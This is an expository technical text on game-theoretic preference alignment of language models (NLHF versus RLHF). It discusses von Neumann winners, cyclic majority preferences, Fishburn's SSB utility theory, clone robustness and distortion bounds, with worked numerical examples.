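Exploitability measures how far a policy is from the target, and it depends only on the policy and the preference probabilities, not on the round or the current opponent. It is also convex, so a mixture of two policies is never more exploitable than the corresponding average of their exploitabilities. Always answering A has an exploitability of 0.05 and always answering C has 0.10, while an even mixture has only 0.025. Because of this convexity, if no small change in a policy's probabilities lowers its exploitability, the policy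 is a von Neumann winner.

The target is therefore well defined. Two developers with the same preference model could rank any two policies by exploitability and agree on the result. But training doesn't necessarily reduce exploitability at every step. Switching from always A to always C gives a policy that beats the old one by 55 to 45 but is twice as exploitable. Even COMAL, whose last policy converges to the von Neumann winner in the running example, raised exploitability in the third round. COMAL does reduce the divergence from the winner every round, but a developer can't compute that divergence without already knowing the winner. Minimising exploitability directly would mean finding the best rival to each candidate policy, which for a language model would take its own training run.

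Updating the preference model with new comparisons between rounds changes the objective that training is supposed to minimise.

### A reward that depends on the policy

The regularised equilibrium does maximise a reward. Hold the opponent *q* fixed. The player then chooses π to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,P(y \succ q) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

since the opponent's own penalty is a constant. This is the RLHF objective with $r(y) = P(y \succ q)$ as the reward, so its solution multiplies each reference probability by $e^{P(y \succ q)/\beta}$. At the equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself, which gives

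$$p(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,P(y \succ p)\Big).$$

The equilibrium is therefore the policy that RLHF would produce if each response's reward were its win rate against that same policy. Horwitz and colleagues write this condition in terms of log-probabilities and call its solution a *quantal response equilibrium*. Economists use this term for an equilibrium between players who choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one.

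The following table gives the policies and their rewards in the running example, with a reference policy of one third each.

| Penalty weight β | Policy: A, B, C (rounded %) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35, 32, 33 | 0.548 | 0.463 | 0.485 |
| 0.1 | 44, 21, 35 | 0.523 | 0.447 | 0.501 |
| 0.01 | 33, 13, 54 | 0.498 | 0.489 | 0.504 |
| toward 0 | 29, 14, 57 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

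Running RLHF with the three rewards in the second row, β = 0.1 and the same reference policy would produce the same policy as NLHF. You couldn't tell from the model's answers to this prompt which method had trained it. So it is wrong to say that RLHF produces a reward maximiser and NLHF doesn't.

Being optimal for some reward is a weak property, though, because any policy $p$ that gives every response $y$ a positive probability is the RLHF optimum for the reward $\beta \log(p(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$. The equilibrium is special because its reward has an independent meaning as a win rate.

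The two methods still differ in where the reward comes from. In RLHF, the developer fits the reward before training the policy on it, whereas in NLHF the reward depends on the policy, so it can't be known until the policy is found. Suppose the developer freezes the rewards from the second row and then removes the penalty. The policy moves to always answering A, which loses to C by 55 to 45. If the rewards were still win rates against the current policy, C's reward would have risen from 0.501 toward 0.55 as the policy answered A more often, which would have moved the policy back toward C.

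Only part of the reward moves in this way. With the earlier split of margins into scores *s* and a remainder *C*,

$$P(y \succ p) \;=\; \tfrac12 + s(y) - \sum_z p(z)\,s(z) + \sum_z p(z)\,C(y,z).$$

The score *s*(*y*) is fixed, and the next term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect the solution. Only the last term, the remainder, makes one response's reward rise or fall relative to another's. Koriyama and Liang point out that when the remainder is zero, the equilibrium is an ordinary RLHF solution.

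The last row of the table shows that the original contrast returns without a penalty. All three rewards equal one half, so every mixture of A, B and C maximises the expected reward. The von Neumann winner is one of these mixtures, but the reward doesn't single it out. Its weights of 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7 are the ones that make the three rewards equal.

### The money pump

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the *money pump*. Imagine a woman who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay a cent for each improvement. She holds A. A trader gives her C for A and a cent, then B for C and a cent, then A for B and a cent. She now holds A again but has lost three cents, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

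A developer who replaced the released policy whenever a majority preferred a new one would have the same problem, paying for a training run at each step of the cycle.

*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017), which proves the theorem about Arrow's conditions described earlier, gives two replies. One is Fishburn's 1991 remark that the money pump "applies transitive thinking [in the form of money] to an intransitive world". This is not very convincing, because the woman ends up with the same answer and less money, and she can see that this is worse without putting answers and money on a common scale.

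Their own, stronger reply is that the trader succeeds by offering two options at a time. If the woman could choose any mixture of A, B and C at the outset, she would take the best one and would not prefer any other option afterwards. With the margins of the running example, she would choose A, B and C with probabilities 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7. Every other option ties with this mixture, so she has no reason to pay for an exchange.

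But she can still lose money because of the ties. She is indifferent between the mixture and A, so she should exchange the mixture for A plus a tenth of a cent. She then pays a cent to exchange A for C, and accepts a tenth of a cent to exchange C for the mixture. She holds the mixture again and has lost 0.8 cents. To avoid this, she has to look ahead and refuse the first offer, so the existence of a best mixture doesn't protect someone who judges each exchange separately.

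### Fishburn's theory of choice without transitivity

In expected utility theory, each outcome *y* has a utility *u*(*y*), and a rational person prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Such preferences can't form a cycle. Fishburn developed a more general theory in which a number $\phi(y,z)$ belongs to each pair of outcomes and is positive when the person prefers *y* to *z*. *Skew-symmetric* means that reversing the pair reverses the sign, and *bilinear* means that the value for two lotteries is an average over their outcomes:

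$$\phi(y,z) = -\phi(z,y), \qquad \phi(p,q) = \sum_y\sum_z p(y)\,q(z)\,\phi(y,z).$$

The person prefers lottery *p* to lottery *q* when $\phi(p,q)$ is positive. *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles* credits Fishburn with showing in 1982 that, under suitable axioms, preferences over lotteries have such a representation. If $\phi(y,z) = u(y) - u(z)$, the theory reduces to expected utility.

According to a summary of Fishburn's *SSB utility theory* (1984), the theory keeps the continuity, convexity and monotonicity of expected utility but drops the transitivity and independence axioms. Independence requires that someone who prefers lottery *p* to lottery *q* also prefers a coin toss between *p* and a third lottery *r* to a coin toss between *q* and *r*. Brandl and Brandt note that people systematically violate independence in experiments. They add that the theory coincides with regret theory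 when lotteries are drawn independently of each other. In regret theory, people judge what they get by comparing it with what they would otherwise have had.

A best lottery exists even when preferences are not transitive. The minimax theorem guarantees some $p^*$ with $\phi(p^*, q) \ge 0$ for every $q$, by the same argument that produced the von Neumann winner. *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions* applied the theory to sequential decision tasks and searched for the best policy, possibly randomized, by solving a game. Its experiments computed such policies for a television contest.

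Brandl and Brandt also show that choosing the best lottery is consistent in a precise sense. They consider two requirements:

- *Contraction*: if a person chooses a lottery from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.
- *Expansion*: if a person chooses a lottery from each of two sets, they also choose it when both sets and all mixtures between them are available.

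They prove that choices meet both requirements exactly when they come from continuous and convex preferences. Continuity means that a tiny change to a lottery doesn't overturn a strict preference. Convexity means, for example, that someone who prefers each of two lotteries to a third also prefers any mixture of the two to it. The result doesn't require preferences to be transitive.

### From one person to a population

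The margins in NLHF have the same form as Fishburn's $\phi$, because reversing a pair changes the sign and the margin between two policies is an average over their responses. If one person had the running example's margins as their $\phi$, the von Neumann winner would be their best lottery. But Fishburn's theory is about one person's preferences, and the margins in the example come from 100 people.

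Fishburn and LaValle (1987), in *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty*, offer a way to connect the two. They describe a person who doesn't know which state of the world is the true one, and who prefers act *f* to act *g* when

$$\int \phi\big(f(s), g(s)\big)\,d\pi(s) \;>\; 0,$$

where π here is the probability of each state *s*. If we read the states as annotators, this becomes an average over annotators. The population then chooses as one person would who didn't know which of the 100 annotators they were going to be, and who cared only about which answer they would prefer and not about how much. This reading gives the collective preference a coherent owner, but an imaginary one.

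Brandl and Brandt define the collective preference as the sum of the individuals' own $\phi$ functions, and call the rule *pairwise utilitarianism*. In that sense maximal lotteries maximise social welfare, as *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* notes. The result requires each individual to prefer the lottery that is more likely to give the answer they rank higher, which creates cycles even for someone with a simple ranking. In the earlier example with the numbers 1 to 9, someone who always prefers the higher number would have cyclic preferences among the three policies. Brandl and Brandt show that if individuals and the group must both follow expected utility, a rule can treat everyone equally and meet Arrow's conditions only when each person sorts the answers into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. The rule is then approval voting, which ranks answers by how many people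 accept them. So someone who believes that annotators maximise expected utility can't use Brandl and Brandt's theorem to defend the von Neumann winner.

The money pump also looks different when applied to a population. The next table shows how the annotators in the running example would vote on the trader's three offers if the fees were too small to change any vote.

| Annotators | Ranking | A for C | C for B | B for A |
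|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C | no | yes | yes |
| 30 | B, C, A | yes | yes | no |
| 25 | C, A, B | yes | no | yes |
| 15 | A, C, B | no | no | yes |
| **Votes in favour** | | **55** | **60** | **70** |

Each exchange passes, but no annotator supports all three. If the trader offered the three as a package, all 100 would refuse, because they would be paying to end up with A, which they already had. The group loses money only because it votes on each exchange separately and forgets the earlier ones. None of its members is irrational, and a developer who remembers the last three releases can stop the cycle. The money pump is therefore a good reason not to retrain after every majority vote, but it gives little reason to think that the population has no defensible collective choice.

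### When a response disappears

The solution depends heavily on which responses are available, as the removal of B from the running example showed. Removing A or C also leaves a single answer.

| Available responses | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| A and C | 0% | – | 100% |
| B and C | – | 100% | 0% |
| A and B | 100% | 0% | – |

When A is removed, B goes from the least likely answer to the only one. It seems odd for an aim to change so much because one option is no longer available.

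The best reply is that the contraction requirement doesn't oblige the group to keep the original mixture, which gives answer B one time in seven and so isn't available once B is removed. The group's preference between A and C hasn't changed either. Removing B matters because B was the only answer that beat C.

Contraction does keep the solution unchanged when the missing response is one that the policy never gives. Brandl and Brandt illustrate this with 100 delegates considering four proposals for dividing a national budget. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The fourth proposal, D, loses badly to A and C but narrowly beats B. The best mixture is 1/6 A, 1/6 B and 2/3 C, and withdrawing D leaves it unchanged, even though D beats B, which is in the mixture.

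A fitted reward is less protected against the removal of an answer, as the colour experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues showed. If the developer removes B and refits the reward to comparisons between A and C, the reward maximiser switches from A to C, even though it never answered B. A developer who keeps the old reward avoids the switch, but that reward still reflects how A and C did against B.

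The practical harm is limited when the policy rarely gives the missing response. Suppose a filter blocks responses that had a total probability *w* under the von Neumann winner, and the remaining probabilities scale up to fill the gap. No remaining rival beat the original policy more than half the time, so none can beat the filtered one by a margin of more than

$$\frac{w}{2(1-w)}.$$

Blocking B in the running example leaves a policy that gives A one third of the time and C two thirds. The formula allows a margin of up to 0.083, but C beats this policy by only 51.7 to 48.3. A developer who doesn't retrain therefore loses little, even though the new equilibrium looks very different from the old one.

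### Before and after the draw

No policy beats the von Neumann winner on average, but a user sees only one answer drawn from it. If that answer is A, 55 of the 100 annotators would exchange it for C. The Stackelberg game accounts for this because its follower sees the answer before replying. In the earlier calculation, the follower won 60 per cent of comparisons against the von Neumann winner but only 55 per cent against a policy that always answers A. Randomising therefore increases the average share of annotators who would exchange the drawn answer for the follower's, so someone who judges answers after the draw should prefer the Stackelberg leader's policy.

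Defenders can reply that the von Neumann winner is a plan and should be compared with other plans. *Decision Analysis under States-Additive SSB Preferences* (1987) explains that people with a version of Fishburn's preferences can find an optimal plan by linear programming once they have set out the whole decision as a table. They can instead work backward through a decision tree, choosing the best option at each step, if their preferences are transitive. With cyclic preferences, "draw an answer and keep it" can be the best plan even though exchanging the answer looks better after the draw.

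The reply is more persuasive when the same question comes up often. If 700 people ask it, about 200 get A, 100 get B and 400 get C, so the lottery describes real frequencies. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* shows that repeated exchanges can even produce these frequencies. Its process uses an urn full of balls, each labelled with an answer:

1. A randomly chosen voter draws two balls and picks the answer they prefer, which becomes the decision for that round.
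2. The voter relabels the other ball with the chosen answer and puts both back.
3. Once in a while, a randomly drawn ball gets a random label instead, so that no answer disappears for good.

If the urn is large enough, the long-run frequencies of the decisions come close to the maximal lottery, and they get closer as random relabelling becomes rarer. In the running example, voters keep turning A into C, C into B and B into A. At shares of 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7, each answer gains balls on average as fast as it loses them. The frequencies can therefore be stable even when a majority wants to exchange the latest answer, and in this process that preference helps to make them stable.

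The process can still choose poor answers in a large share of any limited number of rounds. But if voters arrive, leave or change their minds, it will move toward the new lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues mention the process as a promising basis for alignment that keeps up with changing norms.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* acknowledges that when a decision is made only once, risk-averse voters might prefer a guaranteed outcome to a lottery. It suggests maximal lotteries for colleagues deciding every day where to have lunch, but is more cautious about high-stakes political elections. Users ask language models both kinds of question. A random choice among three styles of birthday message is harmless, but someone who asks once whether to accept a legal settlement gains nothing from other users getting different advice.

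The problem doesn't arise when people can carry out the mixture directly. In the budget example, the delegates combine the proposals instead of drawing one at random, and spend 25 per cent on education, 26.7 on transport, 30 on health and 18.3 on the military. A model can sometimes write an answer that combines A, B and C, but that is a fourth response, and people may like it more or less than they like the other three on average.

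### No measure of absolute quality

The value of the game is one half regardless of the quality of the responses. If A, B and C all contain the same serious error and the annotators rank them as before, the equilibrium is the same and its exploitability is zero. Neither the value nor the exploitability indicates that every answer is wrong.

A fitted reward has the same defect, because only the differences between its scores are meaningful. The defect therefore comes from using comparisons, and choosing RLHF wouldn't fix it. RLHF's one advantage is that the average reward can rise during training and so indicate progress on a fixed scale, while a policy's win rate against its own copy can't rise.

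Developers who use NLHF can measure progress by comparing the policy with a fixed opponent, such as the reference policy. This detects improvement when the reference policy often gives answers that most people reject. It detects no improvement in the running example, because the von Neumann winner ties with every mixture of A, B and C. Against a reference policy that gives each answer a third of the time, its win rate is 50 per cent, even though training has reduced exploitability from 0.05 to zero. Always answering A would win 55 per cent of comparisons with the same reference policy and look like the better result.

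Adding a response that gives no help, such as "I don't know", is a better remedy. If 80 of the 100 annotators prefer it to each of A, B and C, it is the Condorcet winner, and the policy stops giving the flawed answers. If majorities prefer A, B and C to it, the equilibrium doesn't change, but the developer learns that people would rather have any of these answers than none. A majority shows only that an answer is better than no help, not how much better. The win rate against "I don't know" can separate a barely useful answer from a good one, but it does little to separate a good answer from an excellent one once both win 99 per cent of the time. And if the annotators don't notice an error, they will still prefer the wrong answer to "I don't know". To find out whether the answers are correct, the developer has to check them against something other than annotators' preferences.

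## What the equilibrium does for welfare, minorities and near-duplicate answers

Liu and colleagues value the equilibrium partly because a mixed policy preserves minority preferences. In the running example, though, the mixture's probabilities don't correspond to each answer's support.

| Answer | Annotators who rank it first | Annotators who rank it last | Share in the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
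| A | 45 | 30 | 29% |
| B | 30 | 40 | 14% |
| C | 25 | 30 | 57% |

C is the first choice of the fewest annotators but has the largest share of the equilibrium. That share comes from the margin by which A beats B, so it is a poor guide to how many people like C. Under the equilibrium, a randomly chosen annotator gets their favourite answer 31 per cent of the time and their least favourite equally often. If the model always answered A, 45 per cent would get their favourite and 30 per cent their least favourite, so mixing here gives fewer people their favourite without reducing the number who get their least favourite.

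The equilibrium policy mixes responses only when majority preferences form a cycle. If 51 of 100 annotators share a favourite, that response beats every other by at least 51 to 49, so the policy always gives it, even if the other 49 rank it last. A developer who wants minority answers to appear in proportion to their support needs another rule, such as the one Kim and colleagues propose.

### Changing the payoff

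Perhaps the game could be kept and its payoff changed. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study every game in which the first player earns Ψ(*P*(*y* ≻ *z*)) instead of the preference probability itself:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;z\sim\pi'}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ z)\big)\big].$$

The function Ψ can be almost anything. The identity gives NLHF, and the log-odds, log(*t*/(1 − *t*)), give the RLHF objective when the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Assuming that no two responses tie, researchers have found exactly which functions preserve the consistency properties of the von Neumann winner.

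| Property | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| The policy always gives the Condorcet winner, if there is one | Ψ(*t*) < Ψ(½) for *t* < ½, and Ψ(*t*) ≥ Ψ(½) for *t* > ½ |
| It also mixes whenever there is no Condorcet winner | Ψ(*t*) < Ψ(½) for *t* < ½, and Ψ(*t*) + Ψ(1 − *t*) ≥ 2Ψ(½) |
| It never gives a response from outside the Smith set | Ψ(*t*) < Ψ(½) for *t* < ½, and Ψ(*t*) + Ψ(1 − *t*) = 2Ψ(½) |

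The last two rows also assume that Ψ is continuous at one half. The first condition works because a player who always gives the Condorcet winner earns at least Ψ(½), while a player who sometimes gives another answer earns less than Ψ(½) against that strategy. The equality in the last row makes the game symmetric, so neither player gains from going first.

These conditions are loose. Ψ doesn't even have to increase, as long as wins pay at least as much as a tie and losses pay less. Four payoffs that all keep the policy inside the Smith set give quite different mixtures in the running example:

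| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference probability | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| Log-odds | 28% | 14% | 58% |
| One point for any majority win, minus one for a loss | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Square of the margin, negative for a loss | 19% | 5% | 76% |

The general theorem doesn't cover the third payoff, because it jumps at one half, but Shi and colleagues prove separately that it works. The consistency theorems therefore give no reason to prefer giving C 57 per cent rather than 33 or 76.

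Shi and colleagues treat a learned preference model as a distorted version of the true probabilities. If the model gets the direction of every majority right and predicts a tie when a response is compared with itself, the policy finds the Condorcet winner even if the predicted margins are the wrong size. Staying inside the Smith set also requires the predictions for the two orders of a pair to add up to one, which several preference models in use don't guarantee.

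The failure can happen with six responses that form two cycles of three. Majorities are 70 to 30 within each cycle, and every response in the top cycle beats every response in the bottom one by 51 to 49. The preference model predicts the 51 to 49 majorities correctly, but within a cycle it adds ten points to whichever response comes first, giving 0.80 and 0.40 instead of 0.70 and 0.30. If each player spreads their answers evenly within a cycle, the first player averages 0.57 when both answer from the same cycle, and 0.51 or 0.49 when they don't. The first player therefore does better when the cycles match and the opponent does better when they differ, so both have to mix between cycles. In the resulting equilibrium, the first player answers from the bottom cycle 42.5 per cent of the time, although each of those responses loses to every response in the top cycle. Showing the model each pair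 in both orders and averaging its predictions fixes this.

### Why no payoff matches a chosen distribution

Even with so much freedom in choosing Ψ, no single choice produces proportional shares for every population. In the running example, a payoff of 0.30 for a 55–45 win, 0.45 for a 60–40 win and 0.25 for a 70–30 win, with matching losses, gives A, B and C exactly their first-choice shares of 45, 30 and 25 per cent. But these payoffs would give the same mixture for the other population described earlier, which has the same preference probabilities and different first-choice shares.

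The result of Shi and colleagues is stronger because it holds even when the comparisons do determine the target. They assume the Bradley-Terry model and take as the target the *preference-matching policy*, which earlier work by Xiao and colleagues proposed:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_z e^{r(z)}}.$$

With two responses and a 51–49 split, this policy gives them 51 and 49 per cent.

In this setting, the probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the ratio of their probabilities under the target $\pi^*$. So a payoff that a developer could learn from comparisons should be $f(\pi^*_i/\pi^*_j)$ when the players give different responses *i* and *j*, and a constant *C* when they give the same one. The function *f* must be smooth, and neither *f* nor *C* may depend on the target or on the number of responses *n*. Shi and colleagues prove that no such payoff makes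 $\pi^*$ the only solution of the game for every target that gives all responses positive probability.

The proof starts from the opponent's side. If $\pi^*$ is the only solution, the opponent must do equally well with every response *j*, so

$$C\pi^*_j + \sum_{i\neq j}\pi^*_i\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi^*_i}{\pi^*_j}\right)$$

has to be the same for all *j*. This must hold for every target, so it must survive moving a tiny amount of probability from one response to another. Comparing the change for two different values of *j* shows that rescaling *s* can only shift $f(s)+s f'(s)$ by a constant. The smooth functions with this property are

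$$f(s) = a + b\log s + \frac{c}{s}.$$

After this substitution, only the terms $-b\log\pi^*_j$ and $\big(c(n-1)+C-a\big)\pi^*_j$ in the sum vary with *j*. Both must vanish, so *b* must be zero and $c(n-1)$ must equal $a-C$ for every *n*. This requires *c* to be zero and *a* to equal *C*. All payoffs are then the same, and every policy solves the game.

The last step also shows that the theorem no longer holds if the payoff may depend on *n*. A payoff of $-\pi^*_j/\pi^*_i$ for different responses and *n* − 1 for identical ones then makes the target a solution. For a language model, *n* is the number of possible texts, which is enormous and unknown.

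A more useful way around the theorem is to add a penalty, since the theorem concerns only the game without one. If the payoff is the log-odds, the KL penalty has β = 1, and the reference policy is uniform over responses, the regularised equilibrium is exactly the preference-matching policy whenever the Bradley-Terry model holds. RLHF with the same penalty produces the same policy, and Shi and colleagues note that Xiao and colleagues reached the target by slightly modifying the RLHF objective. With an ordinary reference policy, the result is the target multiplied by the reference probabilities. A developer can therefore get proportional shares from a game, but they result from the penalty rather than the competition between players.

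### How much average utility the equilibrium can lose

A policy might ignore minorities and still satisfy people well on average. That depends on how strongly people feel, which a single comparison doesn't record. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average satisfaction a method can lose because it lacks this information.

In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between two responses by a Bradley-Terry model of their own:

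$$P(y \succ z) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\sigma\big(\gamma\,(u(y)-u(z))\big)\big].$$

Utility is averaged over users. The *inverse temperature* γ (β in the paper's notation) sets how reliably users choose the response they like better. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, between the highest average utility any policy could reach and the average utility of the policy the method returns. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case the method achieves only half of the highest possible average utility.

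The randomness in people's choices matters here because it reflects how strongly they prefer one response to another. Suppose that 60 users give *y* a utility of 0.1 and *z* zero, while 40 give *z* a utility of 1 and *y* zero. The average utilities are 0.06 for *y* and 0.40 for *z*. If everyone always picked their preferred response, *y* would win by 60 to 40. With γ = 4.6, the users who slightly prefer *y* choose it only 61 per cent of the time, while those who strongly prefer *z* choose it 99 per cent of the time. As a result, *z* wins by 63 to 37.

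Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of NLHF is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\gamma}}{1-e^{-\gamma}},$$

or about γ/2 when γ is large. The argument is short. Let *W* be average utility, let π be the equilibrium and let *q* be the policy with the highest average utility. The logistic curve has slope ¼ at zero and a lower average slope ℓ = (σ(γ) − ½)/γ between zero and γ. This gives, for any utilities *u* and *v* between 0 and 1,

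$$\sigma\big(\gamma(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \gamma\Big(\tfrac14 u-\ell v\Big).$$

The equilibrium doesn't lose to any policy, including *q*. Averaging the inequality over users and responses therefore gives

$$0 \;\le\; P(\pi\succ q)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \gamma\Big(\tfrac14 W(\pi)-\ell\, W(q)\Big),$$

and so *W*(*q*)/*W*(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which is the bound. The proof never uses the identity of *q*. An unbeaten policy is unbeaten by the best one too, and a developer doesn't need to know which that is.

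| How often a user picks a response of utility 0 over one of utility 1 | γ | Upper bound for NLHF | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 12.0 |

More reliable choices make the guarantee weaker, because a user who never slips looks the same whether their preference is strong or slight.

No method can improve on the NLHF bound when each user supplies one comparison. Suppose γ = 4.6 and there are a thousand responses. One special response has a utility of 1 for 19 per cent of users and zero for the rest. Every other response has a utility of zero for that 19 per cent and 0.1 for the rest. Every pair then splits the population almost exactly in half, and a tiny adjustment makes the ties exact. The special response has an average utility of 0.19 and each of the others 0.08, but no method can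 identify it from the comparisons, so any method can only guess. If each user supplies several comparisons, a method might detect the 19 per cent from the pattern in their answers. Even then, the bound applies to any rule that gives at most an equal share of the probability to a response that loses to all others. Both NLHF and RLHF are such rules.

RLHF does worse than NLHF. Without a KL constraint, its distortion always exceeds the NLHF bound when there are at least three responses, and it grows at least linearly and at most quadratically in γ. DPO returns the same policy as RLHF in this model, so its distortion is the same.

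The gap can become much larger when the policy must stay close to the reference policy. Suppose that 4 per cent of users give response Y a utility of 1 and responses X and Z zero, while the other 96 per cent give Z a utility of 1, X 0.2 and Y zero. The reference policy gives X and Y almost half the time each and Z almost never. The KL limit allows any split between X and Y but prevents the policy from giving Z more than rarely. People prefer X to Y by 69 to 31, but Y wins 4.9 per cent of comparisons with Z and X only 4.4. If 98 per cent of the responses that annotators saw were Z, the fitted reward ranks Y above X. RLHF then nearly always answers Y, with an average utility of 0.04 instead of 0.19, a ratio of 4.8. NLHF compares X with Y directly and chooses X. Gölz and colleagues show that such ratios can grow exponentially with γ, and without limit if the developer's choices of the two responses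 in a pair are correlated. The NLHF bound stays the same in all these cases. It also holds with a KL penalty when NLHF is compared with policies no further from the reference policy than its own.

This is the strongest result in favour of the equilibrium for populations that disagree, but it compares only worst cases. With a KL constraint, RLHF's worst cases arise when annotators see responses very different from those the reference policy gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the annotated responses match the reference policy's, as they roughly do when a developer samples comparisons from the model itself. The result also requires annotators to choose less consistently when they care less about the difference between two responses. In the running example they always choose consistently. If each gives their first choice a utility of 1, their last choice zero and their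 second choice a value in between that is the same for everyone, always answering A gives a higher average utility than the von Neumann winner, whatever that value is.

Average utility is also not the same as fairness, as Gölz and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who wants to favour broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones needs more than one comparison from each annotator. Halpern and colleagues report that two per annotator are enough under some assumptions about the structure of people's preferences.

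### What happens to particular groups

A guarantee about the whole population doesn't extend to each group within it. In the running example, the 30 annotators who rank A over B over C get C, their last choice, 57 per cent of the time. A model can't do well for both this group and the 25 who rank C first unless it uses information about its user.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the distortion bound to this case. Its method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), starts from a list of groups the developer fixes in advance, such as older users or experts. The problem is hard because groups may overlap. Solving a separate game for each group doesn't settle which group's solution applies to an older expert, and solving one for every combination of *K* groups could mean 2ᴷ games with very little data for each.

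For each group, GLHF keeps a distribution over responses and a weight. A user receives a weighted mixture of the distributions for the groups they belong to. When that user compares two responses, GLHF updates all of those groups together and raises a group's weight if its distribution seems to do better than the mixture. The final policy is the average over all rounds of training. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, no fixed distribution over responses beats this policy by more than a small margin on average within any group. By the same argument as for NLHF, each group then gets the optimal distortion bound relative to the best single distribution for that group. The data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group.

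Grouping people with similar preferences gives better guarantees. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, and the policy is allowed to give that response every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups that included everyone. They turned the ratings into one simulated comparison per person and used held-out ratings to measure utility. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?"

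| Average distortion in the worst-off group | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Even choice among the options, without training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The coffee column is evidence against the idea that the equilibrium protects minorities. NLHF raised average utility across the population, but it left the worst-off group further from its best attainable result than choosing a coffee at random did. For the answers about the sky, NLHF left the worst-off group closer to its best attainable result than random choice did. Two of those six answers were false and few personas liked them, so almost any training helped.

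These tests were small, with a handful of options and groups that the researchers chose partly by judgement after looking at a reserved part of the data. The simulated raters always chose the option they had rated higher, and the theory gives no guarantee in that case. With random errors at γ = 4, GLHF still did better than NLHF on coffee (1.09 against 1.27). The larger question is whether a developer should use group membership at all. The method requires each user's group membership during training and afterwards, and Halpern and colleagues warn that fitting answers to each user can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

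### Exact copies of an answer

Language models can phrase one answer in many ways, so a rule that changes its choice when an answer appears more often is a practical problem. Add two exact copies of C to the running example, so that there are five responses, three of them identical. If annotators see all pairs equally often, the Borda scores become

- B: (0.30 + 3 × 0.60) / 4 = 0.525
- A: (0.70 + 3 × 0.45) / 4 = 0.5125
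- each copy of C: (0.55 + 0.40 + 2 × 0.50) / 4 = 0.4875

The policy that maximises the fitted reward switches from A to B, although nobody has changed their mind and 70 of 100 people prefer A to B. B gains because it beats C and is now compared with C three times as often.

The von Neumann winner still gives A 2/7 and B 1/7, and C's 4/7 can be split among the three copies in any proportions. A and B are each compared with a copy of C as often as they were with C before, so their win rates don't change. The same holds for the regularised equilibrium if the reference policy divides C's original probability among the copies.

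Reward fitting can be made robust to near-duplicate responses. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a method *robust to approximate clones* if adding a response very close to an existing one barely changes the rewards. They prove that the standard fit lacks this property. Their remedy weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies nearer to it than to any other, so responses in a crowded region count for less. In the example, each copy of C would count for a third and A would win again. Halpern and colleagues note that the developer then has to decide how to measure distance between responses, and the strength of the guarantee depends on the quality of that measure.

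### Near copies

Two phrasings of an answer are rarely exact copies to every reader. Halpern and colleagues state that adding a near copy can change the maximal lottery, however close the copy is. Some of this change is harmless, because users hardly notice when all of C's probability moves to a slightly preferred phrasing of C.

Adding a near-duplicate can also change an answer's total share. Suppose we add A′, a rewording of A, to the running example. Of the 25 annotators who rank C over A over B, six rank A′ above C but still rank A below C. The other 94 annotators rank A and A′ next to each other and split evenly over which is better. So A′ beats A by 53 to 47, C by 51 to 49 and B by 70 to 30. This makes A′ a Condorcet winner, and the probability of giving some version of A rises from 29 to 100 per cent.

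A closer copy would have less effect in this population, because C leads A by ten votes and it takes six people to reverse that. But if C led by a single vote among 1,001 annotators and the other majorities stayed the same, one person who placed A′ above C would be enough to raise the combined share of A and A′ from about a third to 100 per cent. So no standard of closeness is safe for every population. For any one population with a unique von Neumann winner, though, the combined share of an answer and its copy approaches the original share as the copy gets closer. For instance, when two annotators who rank A over C over B place a new version of C above A, the combined share of C's versions falls only from 57 to 54 per cent.

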